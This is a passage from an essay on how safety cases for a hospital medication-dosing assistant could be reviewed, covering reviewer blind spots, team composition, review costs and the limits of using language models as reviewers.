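Hindsight is weak support because anyone who knows how the Nimrod caught fire can pick out the one earlier incident that mattered from those that didn't. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether their list of fallacies would help students and engineers spot bad arguments. The paper *Safety Cases* raises the more basic question of what kind of research could show that safety cases do any good.

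A trial of the six tests would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant substitutions in some safety cases, give half the reviewers the tests, and count how many substitutions each group found and how many sound arguments it wrongly rejected. The second count matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every substitution.

### What a reviewer may still miss

A reviewer with the same training and tools as the developer may miss the same problems. An expert in neural network verification would probably check that the verifier is sound and that ε is a sensible size, because she knows how to check those things, but neither has anything to do with kidneys. Two such experts would also tend to find the same faults. An estimate of how many faults they missed, based on the overlap between their lists, would then be too low because they had both missed the same ones. Language models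 trained on similar text could mislead a hospital in the same way if it used them as reviewers.

Kelly observes that developers know more about their products than regulators do. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues add that people who write safety cases often assume reviewers share their knowledge, so reviewers have to search the documents to work out the argument. Some respond by commenting mainly on the presentation. These reviewers are also choosing what to assess by how easily it can be checked, since anyone can see that two boxes in a diagram have the same number.

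A small group is probably best placed to review the dosing assistant. A pharmacist can list the ways a dose goes wrong, a nurse can describe what happens when the ward is busy, and a verification expert can explain exactly what the proofs cover. They should write their hazard lists separately, because otherwise the pharmacist and nurse may adopt the verification expert's. They could still miss a hazard inside the software that only its developers would think of, such as an error in how it rounds numbers.

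### The cost of a proper review

Reviews take up experts' time, which is expensive. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) cite this cost as a reason to automate the work. A developer could reasonably object that six more tests would delay useful systems, and that patients are also harmed when a hospital has to wait for a tool that would have prevented errors.

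Much of this work is quick, however. Two people can list hazards and look for accident stories in an afternoon, and asking for the specification's edit history takes one message. Running existing checks on a damaged version may take a day. Testing assumptions on the ward and reading incident reports take longer, but the reviewer can limit both to the claims that the quicker tests have put in doubt. If the team lists hazards and looks for accident stories before it starts on the robustness proof, it may avoid spending months on a property that covers almost none of the ward's photographs.

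The larger expense comes when a review finds that the safety case doesn't cover wrong doses, because somebody then has to do the missing work. That is a cost of making the system safe, and the hospital would face it in some form without the review, possibly after an overdose. Not every system needs the same scrutiny, though. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an owner may stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. An assistant that suggests meal times could pass with far less review than one that recommends doses of a blood thinner.

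Money can also go to the wrong parts of the process. In the Nimrod case, the Ministry of Defence paid for years of analysis and then failed to read it carefully. Having a language model do the reading would reduce the cost, but some of the effort may be worth keeping. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who write good safety cases despite struggling from those who do so because they struggled. A model could reasonably trace cross-references through 400 supporting documents. If it also wrote the list of hazards, the hospital might accept the assistant without anyone on its staff having worked out how a wrong dose could reach a patient.
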